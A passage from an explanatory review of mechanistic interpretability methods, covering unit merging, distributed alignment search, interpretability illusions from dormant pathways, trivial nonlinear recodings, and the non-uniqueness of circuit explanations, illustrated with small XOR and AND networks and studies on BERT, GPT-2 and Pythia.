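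That check needs care because a unit outside the circuit may have a legitimate role. In the example network, h3 is left over under the XOR-first alignment, but swapping its value can change the output because h3 carries c. This doesn't mean the XOR gate is wrong. If we add a variable to the circuit for h3's copy of c, no unit that affects the output is left over.

### Merging units

If two units are equal, a smaller network should be able to manage with one of them. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, turns this idea into a procedure:

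1. **Replace.** Choose which units to keep. Replace each of the others with a constant or with an affine function of the kept units, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant.
2. **Fold.** Build the replacements into the weights. For a constant, multiply it by the unit's outgoing weight and add the result to the next layer's bias. For an affine function, distribute the outgoing weight among the kept units and put the constant part in the bias.
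3. **Test.** Make the same swaps of kept units in the original network and the smaller one, and compare the outputs.

Folding is exact, so the smaller network gives the same output as the original network with the replacements in place. Any error comes from the replacements.

For the network with o = v + K(u − v), we can replace u with v. The outgoing weight of v becomes (1 − K) + K = 1, so the smaller network is o = v, which gives the right output on every input for any K. But if we swap only v, setting it to s while u stays at b, the original network gives s + K(b − s) and the smaller one gives s. They agree on every swap only if K is 0. If we swap u and v together in the original, the two networks always agree. The remaining unit therefore stands for the pair, even though it looks like v.

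Merging units that aren't equal can do little damage to accuracy. In the example network, h2 is half of the XOR gate and averages 0.25 over the eight inputs. Replacing it with that constant gives y = ReLU(h1 + h3 − 0.75), which is wrong only on (0,1,1). The best affine replacement, (1 − h1)/3, makes the same single mistake.

Asiaee also compares ways of choosing which units to replace. Variance-based pruning removes the units whose activations vary least. Asiaee's alternative multiplies a unit's variance by the sum of its squared outgoing weights. This product estimates how much replacing the unit would change the logits, the network's raw output scores.

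In the network with two copies of x, if x is 1 half the time, u and v both have variance 1/4 for every K, so variance can't distinguish them. The logit-based scores are K²/4 for u and (1 − K)²/4 for v. When K is 1, v scores 0, and the method correctly selects it for removal.

Rescaling also affects the two methods differently. Multiplying a unit's activations by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 multiplies its variance by 100 but leaves its logit-based score unchanged. Asiaee tested this on an image classifier by rescaling 256 units by random factors between 0.01 and 100. Before and after the rescaling, Asiaee used each method to choose half of the units to keep. The overlap between a method's two selections is the number of units in both divided by the number in at least one.

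| Method | Overlap between the two selections |
|---|---|
| Logit-based score | 1.000 |
| Variance | 0.346 |
| Random choice | 0.333 |

Two random halves share about a quarter of the units and together cover about three quarters, so chance gives an overlap of one third. Selecting units by variance did hardly better. The two networks computed the same function, so a selection that changes so much between them can't be a fact about the mechanism. On a second image network, selecting by variance gave an overlap of 0.374, again close to chance, while the logit-based score still gave an overlap of 1.000.

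A method can pass the rescaling test and still select units poorly. Without rescaling, when the first classifier kept half its units, the smaller network agreed with the original on 67.5% of swaps with the logit-based score and 66.6% with variance. Affine replacement reached only 28.2%, well below the 53.8% for units chosen at random. Asiaee suggests that its extra flexibility can lead it to overfit the sample used to fit the replacements.

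Swaps can also detect damage that accuracy does not measure. When the logit-based score was used to choose which 256 of 512 units to keep in a network that recognises handwritten digits, the smaller network had 98.0% accuracy but agreed with the original on only 78.2% of swaps.

Asiaee also tried the method on a network trained to compute (x1 AND x2) XOR (x3 OR x4), with four irrelevant inputs added. With 32 of 64 units kept, the smaller network was right on essentially every test input and agreed with the original on 92.7% of swaps. These figures compare the smaller network with the larger one, not with the circuit, so they don't establish which units carry the AND and which carry the OR, although Asiaee takes them as confirmation that the method recovers the circuit's structure.

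## How are gates found when they are spread across many units?

The alignments so far gave each circuit variable its own group of units, but a trained network may not have this structure. A single unit can carry parts of several variables, and then no grouping of whole units separates them, even if the network computes the gate.

### A gate hidden by a rotation

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes p AND q. It has two hidden units, which we can call g1 and g2, and no ReLU:

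- g1 = cos(20°)·p − sin(20°)·q, or about 0.94p − 0.34q
- g2 = sin(20°)·p + cos(20°)·q, or about 0.34p + 0.94q
- o = g1 + g2 − 1.8, which counts as 1 when it is above 0

| p | q | g1 | g2 | o | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 1 |

The obvious circuit stores p in one variable and q in another, then returns their AND. Suppose we align g1 with p and g2 with q. If the base is (0,1) and the source is (1,1), swapping p in the circuit gives 1 AND 1 = 1. After the same swap in the network, g1 becomes 0.60 and g2 stays at 0.94, so o is −0.26 and the network outputs 0.

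That is the only failure among the 16 possible swaps of g1. The alignment therefore scores 94%, compared with 75% for a unit with no effect. The alignment is still wrong, because g1 depends on q as well as p.

On a graph, the four inputs are the corners of a square, and the hidden layer turns this square by 20 degrees around the origin. Turning it back gives two new coordinates:

- f1 = cos(20°)·g1 + sin(20°)·g2 = p
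- f2 = −sin(20°)·g1 + cos(20°)·g2 = q

We can repeat the failed swap in these coordinates. The base has (f1, f2) = (0,1) and the source has (1,1). Taking f1 from the source and f2 from the base gives (1,1). In the original units, this is g1 = 0.60 and g2 = 1.28, so o is 0.08 and the answer is 1, as the circuit predicts. All 16 swaps of f1 pass, because combining p from one input with q from another always gives the coordinates of some real input.

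The circuit fails under one alignment and passes under another in the same network. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the failure was spurious, since nothing required us to use single units as coordinates. The rule against overlap now applies to directions instead of units. The variables share units, but their directions are at right angles, so we can still change one variable without changing the other.

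A rotation can also simplify a group of units we already know. In the example network, the output unit uses only the sum h1 + h2. If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees, one new coordinate is (h1 + h2)/√2. This coordinate carries a XOR b by itself, and swapping only this coordinate passes all 64 tests. But some of those swaps create states that the network can't produce on its own. When h1 is 1 and h2 is 0 on the base, and a equals b on the source, the swap sets the pair to (0.5, −0.5), and a ReLU unit can never have a negative activation.

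### Learning the rotation

We could work out the angle of 20 degrees from the weights. In a trained network with hundreds of units in each layer, researchers have to search for the rotation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by gradient descent, the same step-by-step error reduction that trains neural networks:

1. **Choose a circuit and a location.** The researcher picks a layer and decides how many rotated coordinates each circuit variable gets.
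2. **Generate swaps.** Each training example has a base, one or more sources, and the answer that the circuit gives after the swap.
3. **Rotate.** Run the network on the base and the sources, and multiply each run's activations in the chosen layer by a rotation matrix R.
4. **Swap.** Replace the variable's coordinates in the base run with those from the source run.
5. **Rotate back.** Multiply by the inverse of R to get ordinary activations, then run the rest of the network.
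6. **Adjust.** Compare the network's output with the circuit's answer, and change R slightly to reduce the error. The network's weights and the circuit stay fixed.
7. **Score.** After many rounds, compute the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with the final R.

When a variable gets only one coordinate, the swap has a simple formula. Let v be a direction of length 1, h_b the layer's activations on the base and h_s its activations on the source. The new activations are

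h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)·v

where v·h measures how far h extends along v. In the AND network, the direction for p is v = (0.94, 0.34). It measures 0 on the base (0,1) and 1 on the source (1,1), so the swap adds v to (−0.34, 0.94) and gives (0.60, 1.28), as before.

R has to be orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect the space but can't stretch it, bend it or lose information. Earlier methods tried one grouping of units after another, which soon becomes impractical and can never find a rotated variable. DAS avoids both problems, but it chooses the alignment by improving the same score that is used to test it. A high score is therefore weaker evidence than the same score for a grouping that someone proposed before running any swaps.

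### The first experiments

The main test in 2023 was hierarchical equality, the task of judging whether two pairs of objects match in the same way. Geiger and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers, representing each object as a list of random numbers. The networks made no errors, even on objects they had not seen in training. The researchers then tested three circuits, all of which solve the task:

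- **Both equalities:** test each pair for equality, then compare the two results.
- **Left equality:** test only the left pair as an intermediate step, and do everything else at the end.
- **First object:** copy the first object, and do everything else at the end.

The table gives the IIA for the largest number of coordinates they tried in each network. Guessing would score about 0.50.

| Circuit | Units per layer | Coordinates per variable | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
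|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Both equalities | 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Left equality | 16 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Left equality | 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| First object | 16 | 8 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| First object | 32 | 16 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Without a rotation, the results were much worse. For the circuit with both equalities, a search over blocks of neighbouring units reached only 0.60 in layer 1, and the grouping closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. The scores in the table are the best of three runs and were measured on the same swaps used to train the rotation, so they probably overstate somewhat how well the method works.

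The high scores for left equality are consistent with those for both equalities, since a network that computes both must compute the left one. The comparison with the first object is more informative, because a rotation should have found that object too if the layer simply stored its inputs in rotated form.

To check this further, the researchers learned a second rotation inside the coordinates for left equality and looked for a part that encoded the first object. It scored about 0.51. They concluded that the network had computed an abstract relation and had not retained the objects themselves.

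The same check gave the opposite result for a language model. The researchers trained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". In layer 9 of 12, DAS found one set of 256 coordinates for whether the first word entails the second and another for negation, with an IIA of 100%. But the entailment coordinates split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with scores of 0.97 to 0.98. The layer stored the two words separately, and interventions on the entailment coordinates worked because replacing both words also replaces the relation between them.

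A location can therefore get a perfect score for a gate when it only holds the gate's inputs. This also happens in the earlier network whose hidden units copy a, b and c. Swapping the copies of a and b together passes every test for a XOR b, even though a later layer computes the XOR.

Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on random, untrained networks, which solved the equality task no better than chance. DAS couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but the IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They took the test as a check that DAS can't build new behaviour from random structure, but the rise in IIA also shows that DAS has more chances to find a usable rotation as the layer grows.

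### Dormant pathways

A learned direction can also mix parts of a layer that have nothing to do with each other. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how such a mixture can pass every swap. Their smallest example takes a number x, has three hidden units and outputs x:

- k1 = x, with an outgoing weight of 0. It varies with the input but has no effect on the output.
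- k2 = 0, with an outgoing weight of 2. It could change the output but never varies, so they call it dormant.
- k3 = x, with an outgoing weight of 1. It carries x to the output.

Swapping k1 and k2 together doesn't change the output, because k1 has no effect on it and k2 is 0 on every input. But swapping along the direction halfway between them, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), can change it. If x is 0 on the base and 1 on the source, the formula above adds 0.5 to both k1 and k2. The hidden units become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the output is 2 · 0.5 + 0 = 1.

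The same swap works for any two inputs, so the direction v gets a perfect score. But k3, which normally carries x, still has its base value. The difference in k1 between the two inputs has switched on k2. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the swap creates a route for x instead of finding the one the network uses.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on the kind of sentence about Mary and John described earlier, which repeats one name and should end with the other. The model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second. An earlier hand analysis had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send this information to heads in layers 9 to 11, with no significant contribution from the MLP layers in between. (An MLP layer is a block of ordinary hidden units inside a language model.)

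Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name was removed by swapping the value along each direction. A figure above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average after the swap.

| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
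|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, but swapping the entire layer, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the correct answer. Removing the part of the direction that can't influence later layers also eliminated most of its effect. If the direction had carried the name's position, removing that part should have made little difference. A similar test on the direction in the residual stream left its effect at 127.5%.

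This can easily happen in MLP layers. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so changing the hidden units along at least 2,304 independent directions has no effect on the rest of the model. Makelov and colleagues expect to find misleading directions in every MLP layer between two components that exchange information. They also use dormant pathways to explain why a small edit to a model's weights can change a fact it states even if those weights don't store the fact.

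Whether v is an illusion in the three-unit network depends partly on how we describe it. Let m1 = k1 + k2 and m2 = k1 − k2. The output is m1 − m2 + k3, and m1, m2 and k3 all equal x on every input. This is the earlier network o = n1 + n2 − n3 in new coordinates. The swap along v changes only m1, which now looks like a genuine copy of x whose effect m2 normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues accept this and show that, after a suitable rotation, v takes over the role of k3. They reply that so many layers are unlikely to contain pairs that cancel perfectly, and that a similar redescription of GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components.

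Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. The method for detecting illusions can therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, though they credit the examples with moving the field forward. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the paper it criticises.

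The objection to the definition is convincing for the three-unit network, where only the choice of coordinates separates k3 from v. It matters less for GPT-2. The MLP layer as a whole does not pass on the name's position, whether it contains a dormant pathway or two signals that cancel. A researcher who reported only the 46.7% would have said that the layer does pass it on. Swapping the whole layer as well is an easy way to catch this mistake.

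### Recoding without limits

A rotation is a modest kind of map. Sutter and colleagues ask what happens if the map can be any reversible recoding of a layer, including one that bends and reshuffles the activations arbitrarily. They prove that every circuit that solves the task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
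- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that produce it.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the circuit's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The abstraction covers all swaps that use values from real inputs. We can follow the idea of the proof on the network that copies a, b and c, if its later layers are those of the example network. The AND-first circuit, with P = a AND c and Q = b AND c, failed there because P and Q both needed the copy of c. An unrestricted recoding removes the obstacle:

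1. Number the eight inputs from 0 to 7, and recode the hidden layer so that all three new coordinates equal the input's number. The input (0,1,0) becomes (2,2,2), and (1,0,1) becomes (5,5,5).
2. Read P from the first coordinate and Q from the second. This works because each coordinate identifies the whole input.
3. Swap P with (0,1,0) as the base and (1,0,1) as the source. The new state is (5,2,2). No input produces it, so we can decide which activations it stands for.
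4. The circuit predicts 1 XOR 0 = 1. We therefore choose activations for which the network outputs 1, such as (0, 1, 1.01).
5. Do the same for the other mixed states, using different activations each time so that the recoding stays reversible.

If P, Q and the spare coordinate can each come from a different input, there are 512 states, of which 504 are mixed. The network has infinitely many activation patterns for each answer, so every mixed state can be assigned its own pattern that gives the answer the circuit predicts. The AND-first circuit now passes every swap, although the network never computes P or Q. Step 4 used the circuit's predictions to build the recoding, so no swap could have shown them to be wrong.

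This trick doesn't work on the example network because its hidden activations don't determine a AND c. No recoding can recover information that a layer has discarded.

Most real networks are less well protected. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind language models, almost surely keep all inputs distinct when their weights are random. In a network trained on hierarchical equality, they checked 1,280,000 inputs and found no two with the same activations, although the smallest distance between any two fell from about 0.085 at the input to about 0.0003 by the third hidden layer. A powerful enough map can still recover information that a network has almost discarded.

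The theorem proves that a suitable recoding exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the hierarchical equality experiment, replacing the rotation with a more powerful map, a reversible neural network that they trained on swaps. With a rotation, the scores for the two equality circuits fell sharply by the third layer, as they had in 2023. With the reversible network, they were close to perfect in every layer. The original finding that the equality variables sit in the first layer therefore depends on using a rotation.

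The nonlinear map also removed the differences between rival circuits' scores. One task asks for (A AND B) OR (B AND C), where A, B and C each say whether two objects are equal. A circuit can compute the two ANDs first, or it can compute A OR C first and then AND the result with B. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the version with two ANDs. With a rotation, that circuit scored 100% in the second layer and its rival about 75%. In a network trained to use the rival, the rival scored 100% and the version with two ANDs about 65%. With the nonlinear map, both circuits scored 100% or close to it in both networks.

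The most striking results came from networks that couldn't do the task at all:

- For random, untrained networks on hierarchical equality, the most complex maps gave an IIA above 80%.
- For random, untrained Pythia language models on the task with the repeated name, the IIA reached 100%.
- In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the ability to do this task began to appear around training step 3,000. The most complex map scored almost perfectly both before and after that point, while the score for a rotation rose roughly in step with the model's ability.

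These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained model can't have been using the circuit, so the map must have supplied the missing computation.

The one clear exception was the circuit that copies the first object, which stayed near 50% for all kinds of map. The reversible network never got above 55%, even on the 1,280,000 swaps it was trained on. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, it scored over 99% on them, presumably by memorising them.

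### Which maps should count?

Philosophers discussed this problem long before neural networks became common. On a simple theory of computation, a physical system runs a program if we can map its states to the program's states so that they follow each other in the right order. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this theory makes such claims trivial, because someone can always invent a mapping afterwards. In a 1996 paper, David Chalmers considered whether a rock implements every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of computing machine. He answered that the system must also have separate parts that correspond to parts of the computation, with matching causal relations between them.

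Causal abstraction makes this demand precise. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues read the theorem by Sutter and colleagues as a stronger version of the old argument, because it shows that even a mapping that gets every intervention right can be trivial if nothing limits how it recodes the system.

One definition of implementation has two steps. We first translate the system into new variables with a reversible map from an allowed class, then group those variables as in constructive abstraction. If no translation is allowed, the groups consist of whole units. Allowing rotations gives distributed alignment search (DAS), and allowing every reversible map gives the trivial result.

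One of their examples uses an odd translation. A circuit for hierarchical equality has two intermediate variables: D1 records whether the first pair matches, and D2 is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but D1 XNOR D2 always has that value, so a translation can treat it as a variable. The circuit then counts as an implementation of the obvious one, which has a variable for each pair. But changing the second pair's variable in the obvious circuit can require new rules for several variables in the real one.

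Geiger and colleagues hold that the circuit with D1 and D2 implements the obvious one, though many people would say it doesn't really. They think any translation that gets the interventions right is enough for implementation, because it gives us control over the system in the circuit's terms. In their view, an odd translation lacks explanatory value but still counts. This keeps the definition intact, but it means that "the network implements this circuit" can be true and explain almost nothing, so anyone who makes the claim still has to defend the translation.

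Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations. A common argument is that later layers can easily read information stored along a direction. Sutter and colleagues recommend this restriction when there is reason to think that the network stores its variables this way.

Networks don't always store variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's size. They know of no causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model. However, even a linear map may learn part of the task itself, since Sutter and colleagues sometimes got a higher IIA with one than the model's own accuracy on the task.

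If we choose a map without looking at the circuit's predictions, it can't have been fitted to them. Makelov and colleagues derived a direction from the internals of GPT-2 Small by calculating which change to the residual stream would most strongly shift the later heads' attention from one name to the other. Swapping along this direction removed 111.5% of the preference for the correct name, even though they hadn't trained the direction on the results of swaps. This is strong evidence, but getting it requires already knowing a good deal about the mechanism.

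Researchers who can't fix the map can at least report how complex it had to be. Researchers who use probes faced the same trade-off, since a powerful enough probe can memorise what it is supposed to detect. They tried measuring how much a probe could memorise and plotting its accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues say that this debate was never settled.

Geiger and colleagues put most weight on whether a translation between network and algorithm predicts new cases. If a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing two relations, the child should also be able to solve it with shapes and arrows. A translation that works only on the inputs used to find it gives no reason to expect similar success on new ones. They point to a 2025 study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle altered versions of a task, such as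 prices in another currency.

They also say that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps, which would make trivial maps less of a problem in practice. But this is true mainly of the first-object circuit, and the maps for most of the other circuits could be learned.

The best evidence for this demand comes from an extra experiment with the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with different names. The nonlinear map now failed on the untrained model but still scored perfectly on the trained one. A rotation also did reasonably well on the trained model.

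But it matters how much the test inputs differ from the training inputs. The scores above 80% for untrained networks on hierarchical equality also came from inputs the map had not seen in training, but these were random vectors drawn in the same way as the training ones. In the language model, new sentences with familiar names didn't expose the problem either, and only sentences with new names did.

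## Can several logic circuits pass the same tests?

Sutter and colleagues got rival circuits to pass the same tests by allowing very flexible maps. Méloux and colleagues showed that this can also happen when the maps are simple and the variables are whole units. They checked every candidate explanation of their small networks to see whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation satisfies the chosen criteria. They found overwhelming evidence that the explanations are not identifiable.

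### What it takes for an explanation to be unique

Identifiability is an idea from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the available data could in principle pin it down to one value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks. Whether an explanation is unique depends on three choices:

- the questions it has to answer about the network, such as what happens after a given swap, and how much each question counts
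- the kinds of explanation allowed, such as circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates
- how to score a wrong answer

An explanation e then has an average error of

L(e) = average over questions q of D(N(q), e(q))

where N(q) is the network's answer, e(q) is the answer that follows from the explanation, and D scores the difference. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest average error, apart from differences that everyone has agreed to ignore. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a special case. If the questions are swaps that all count equally, and D is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then IIA is 1 − L(e).

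The example network shows how much the choice of questions matters. Suppose we interpret each hidden unit as a bit and the output unit as a three-input gate.

1. Each hidden unit takes two values, and either can count as 1. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to name the values.
2. The eight inputs produce only six of the eight combinations of h1, h2 and h3, because h1 and h2 are never both 1. The output gate can do anything on the other two combinations, so four different gates fit.
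3. Together, 32 explanations match every activation and every output on all eight inputs.
4. Swapping h1 alone produces the two missing combinations. As the earlier swaps of h1 showed, only the majority gate fits those too, so 8 explanations remain.

Those eight differ only in which activation is labeled 1, so the explanation is now unique if we ignore labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that if some candidate answers every question correctly, removing questions can only increase the number of candidates that pass.

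### Two strategies and four searches

Méloux and colleagues divide the methods of mechanistic interpretability into two strategies:

- **Where, then what.** Find a subnetwork that reproduces the behaviour by itself, then work out which gates its units implement.
- **What, then where.** Propose an algorithm, then use swaps to look for the parts of the network that carry its variables.

Each strategy involves two searches, and either can return more than one answer. The table gives the results for the main XOR network, which has two hidden layers of three units each.

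| Strategy | Search | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Where, then what | Subnetworks that compute XOR without error | 85 |
| Where, then what | Ways to read a subnetwork's units as gates | 535.8 per subnetwork on average |
| What, then where | Algorithms that fit the network | two candidates |
| What, then where | Places where those algorithms fit | 159 alignments with perfect IIA |

Multiplying the first two results gives 45,543 combinations of a subnetwork and a gate reading for a function whose truth table has four rows. A researcher who stopped at the first perfect result would have seen no sign of the others.

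Wider hidden layers made the problem much worse. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Some of this growth occurs because a wider network has many more subsets to try. But a researcher needs the tests to leave only one explanation, so a falling share of successes doesn't help if the number of successes keeps rising.

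Méloux and colleagues still found more than one explanation per network when they trained networks on several gates at once, although a network that has to compute more might be expected to allow fewer. They also found 3,209 qualifying subnetworks in a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so the problem isn't confined to truth tables.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a later study of small networks trained on Boolean tasks, examined what produces these ties. Larger hidden layers again led to many more equivalent subnetworks. Training methods that encourage sparse weights, an obvious remedy, were only weakly linked to uniqueness. Task difficulty mattered more. As tasks got simpler, networks collapsed to one causal pathway with more and more redundant subnetworks.

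### Which explanations really conflict?

A count like 45,543 doesn't measure how many different mechanisms there are. Two explanations can differ in several ways, and only some of those differences make them incompatible.

| What differs | Example | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Names | X stands for a XOR b, or for its negation | Yes |
| Detail | One XOR gate, or its two halves h1 and h2 | Yes |
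| Location | Either of two copies of h1 is enough | Yes |
| Untested combinations | The output gate is a majority gate, or an OR followed by an AND | Only for combinations that real inputs produce |
| Intermediate values | The whole mechanism is the XOR-first circuit, or the AND-first circuit | No |

The appendix by Méloux and colleagues lists 24 ways to read a single subnetwork as logic gates. These all describe the same units, so they can't differ in location. The appendix also lists 12 alignments for four formulas, so at least one formula fits in several places.

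Several explanations of a network can differ only in location. If we add a copy of h1 to the example network and give each copy an outgoing weight of 0.7, three sets of units reproduce the truth table, one with both copies and two with a single copy each. On (1,0,1), both copies together give y = 0.7 + 0.7 + 1 − 1 = 1.4, and one copy alone gives 0.7. Both values count as 1. On (1,0,0), both copies give 0.4 and one gives 0, so the answer is 0 either way. The original network has only one such set, because deleting any of its hidden units causes an error.

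All three sets compute the same XOR gate in the same way. Explanations based on different sets would conflict only if someone also claimed that the chosen copy is the only one that matters.

Rival algorithms can share a network too. Let one half of a network be the example network, with output y1, and let the other half be the network built from the AND-first circuit, with output y2. The final output is

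y = max(y1, y2).

If we delete either half of the network, the other half still gives the right answer on all eight inputs. The search for subnetworks therefore finds two circuits that pass every test but use different gates. Each correctly describes a part of the network that is sufficient to produce the right answers, but neither describes how the whole network works.

Swaps in the intact network expose the problem. Suppose the base is (1,0,1) and we replace h1 and h2 with their values from (0,0,0). The XOR-first circuit predicts an output of 0, but y2 is still 1, so the network outputs 1. Aligning X with {h1, h2} passes 56 of the 64 swaps, as does aligning P = a AND c with its unit in the other half. Testing a subnetwork in isolation can't reveal these failures, because it removes the other half.

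### When both rivals pass every swap

Perfect swap scores don't rule out a real conflict either. Take a network with two copies of P, called p1 and p2, and two copies of Q = b AND c, called q1 and q2. Its output is

y = ReLU(h1 + h2 + h3 − 1) + |p1 − q1| − |p2 − q2|.

On every ordinary input, each of the three terms equals (a XOR b) AND c. The last two cancel, so the network computes that function.

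- Swapping h1 and h2 changes only the ReLU term. The output becomes X from the source AND c from the base, as the XOR-first circuit predicts.
- Swapping p1 changes only the middle term. The ReLU term and the last term cancel instead, so the output is P from the source XOR Q from the base. The AND-first circuit predicts exactly that.

Both circuits score 64 out of 64 on these swaps, although they disagree about the intermediate values that lead to the answer.

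Each circuit fails when we test the units it leaves out. The XOR-first circuit leaves out p1, but setting p1 to 1 on the input (0,0,0) raises the output from 0 to 1. The AND-first circuit leaves out h1 and h2, but setting both to 0 on (1,0,1) lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their swap tests, noting that IIA does not fully implement causal abstraction because causal abstraction has to account for every unit in the network. Whether the two circuits qualify as causal abstractions depends on which formal definition is used. Both circuits fail Beckers and Halpern's definition, which requires that changing a left-out unit have no effect. Geiger and colleagues' definition allows left-out units to influence the output, so both circuits count as perfect abstractions of this network.

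The 159 alignments may not all be artefacts of this kind. Some may differ only in location or detail, but we can't identify which ones from the count alone.

### Simplicity as a tiebreaker

When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. This rules out explanations with unnecessary parts, such as a connection that a subnetwork keeps but doesn't need. More than one explanation can still remain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of two backup units, A and B, which both copy the input and feed an OR gate. One minimal explanation keeps A and the other keeps B. The explanations are otherwise identical, so any preference that treats the units alike must rate them equally.

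Changing one unit at a time rules out both single-unit accounts, because removing either unit alone leaves the output unchanged. The correct account includes both units and the OR gate that joins them.

The paper calls this situation overdetermination, meaning that the network contains several routes that are each sufficient, and it calls for more varied interventions. The paper distinguishes it from underspecification, in which the evidence is too thin to separate explanations. Restricting the kinds of explanation allowed helps with underspecification.

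### An attempt to choose between two subnetworks

The 2026 LessWrong series "Which Circuit is it?", whose fourth post is *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, looked for a test that would pick out one subnetwork. The main network learned XOR and has two hidden layers of two tanh units each. Tanh is a smooth function that levels off near −1 and 1. The search covered each choice of units and, for each, the possible sets of connections between them.

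Several subnetworks gave the right answer on all four inputs, and many weren't contained in one another. Choosing the one with the fewest connections didn't narrow them to one, since some had the same number of connections but different wiring. The posts then compare each of two sets of units, numbered 34 and 44, with the full network.

Adding noise to the inputs made all the subnetworks sometimes disagree with the full network, but didn't clearly distinguish the two leading ones. Unusual inputs such as (0,10), a scaled-up version of (0,1) that should still give 1, didn't clearly distinguish them either. The two subnetworks' raw outputs differed, but both roughly followed the full network's.

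These results depended on how the full network was trained. The original was trained on noisy inputs. In a second network, trained almost without noise, the tests separated the candidates more but ranked them inconsistently. Subnetwork 44 handled noise better than subnetwork 47 but did worse on unusual inputs. Some subnetworks outperformed the full network under noise, which counts against them as explanations, because an explanation should reproduce the network's errors as well as its successes.

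**Interventions.** The next tests changed individual units and compared the effects:

| Units changed | Ordinary values | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the subnetwork | 34 follows the full network slightly better than 44 | Most subnetworks pass |
| Outside the subnetwork | Both pass easily | All subnetworks fail |

The extreme values inside the subnetwork were probably uninformative, because tanh flattens out and different subnetworks then respond in much the same way. The failures outside it are more interesting, because large changes to the other units affected the answer, which shouldn't happen if the subnetwork were the whole mechanism. 34 does best on a plain average over the four tests, but according to the post, the gap is too small to settle the question.

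Failures at extreme values show that the excluded units can influence the answer, but an account of how the network handles its usual inputs may still be correct.

**Transplants.** *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* treats the whole subnetwork as one component and the rest of the network as its environment. Restoring and removing the component's signal, as in the earlier clean and corrupted runs, tests whether the component is sufficient and necessary. The post then does the same to the environment:

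- *Completeness:* copying the environment's clean activations into the corrupted run should not bring the answer back.
- *Independence:* copying the environment's corrupted activations into the clean run should leave the answer intact.

Several subnetworks scored perfectly on sufficiency and necessity, but only subnetwork 34 had the top score on completeness. It also had the top score on independence. The useful evidence came from testing the parts that the explanation left out, as it did for the network with cancelling terms.

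Even then, the tests identified a set of units but not all the connections between them. Several versions of subnetwork 34, with different connections between the same units, got identical scores. The post suggests that comparing activations may not be able to distinguish these versions and proposes looking at the weights next. Which gates the units of 34 implement also remains open, because the tests compared only subnetworks.

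### Alternatives in language models

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can test every subset of a small group of its units. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 hidden units in small versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

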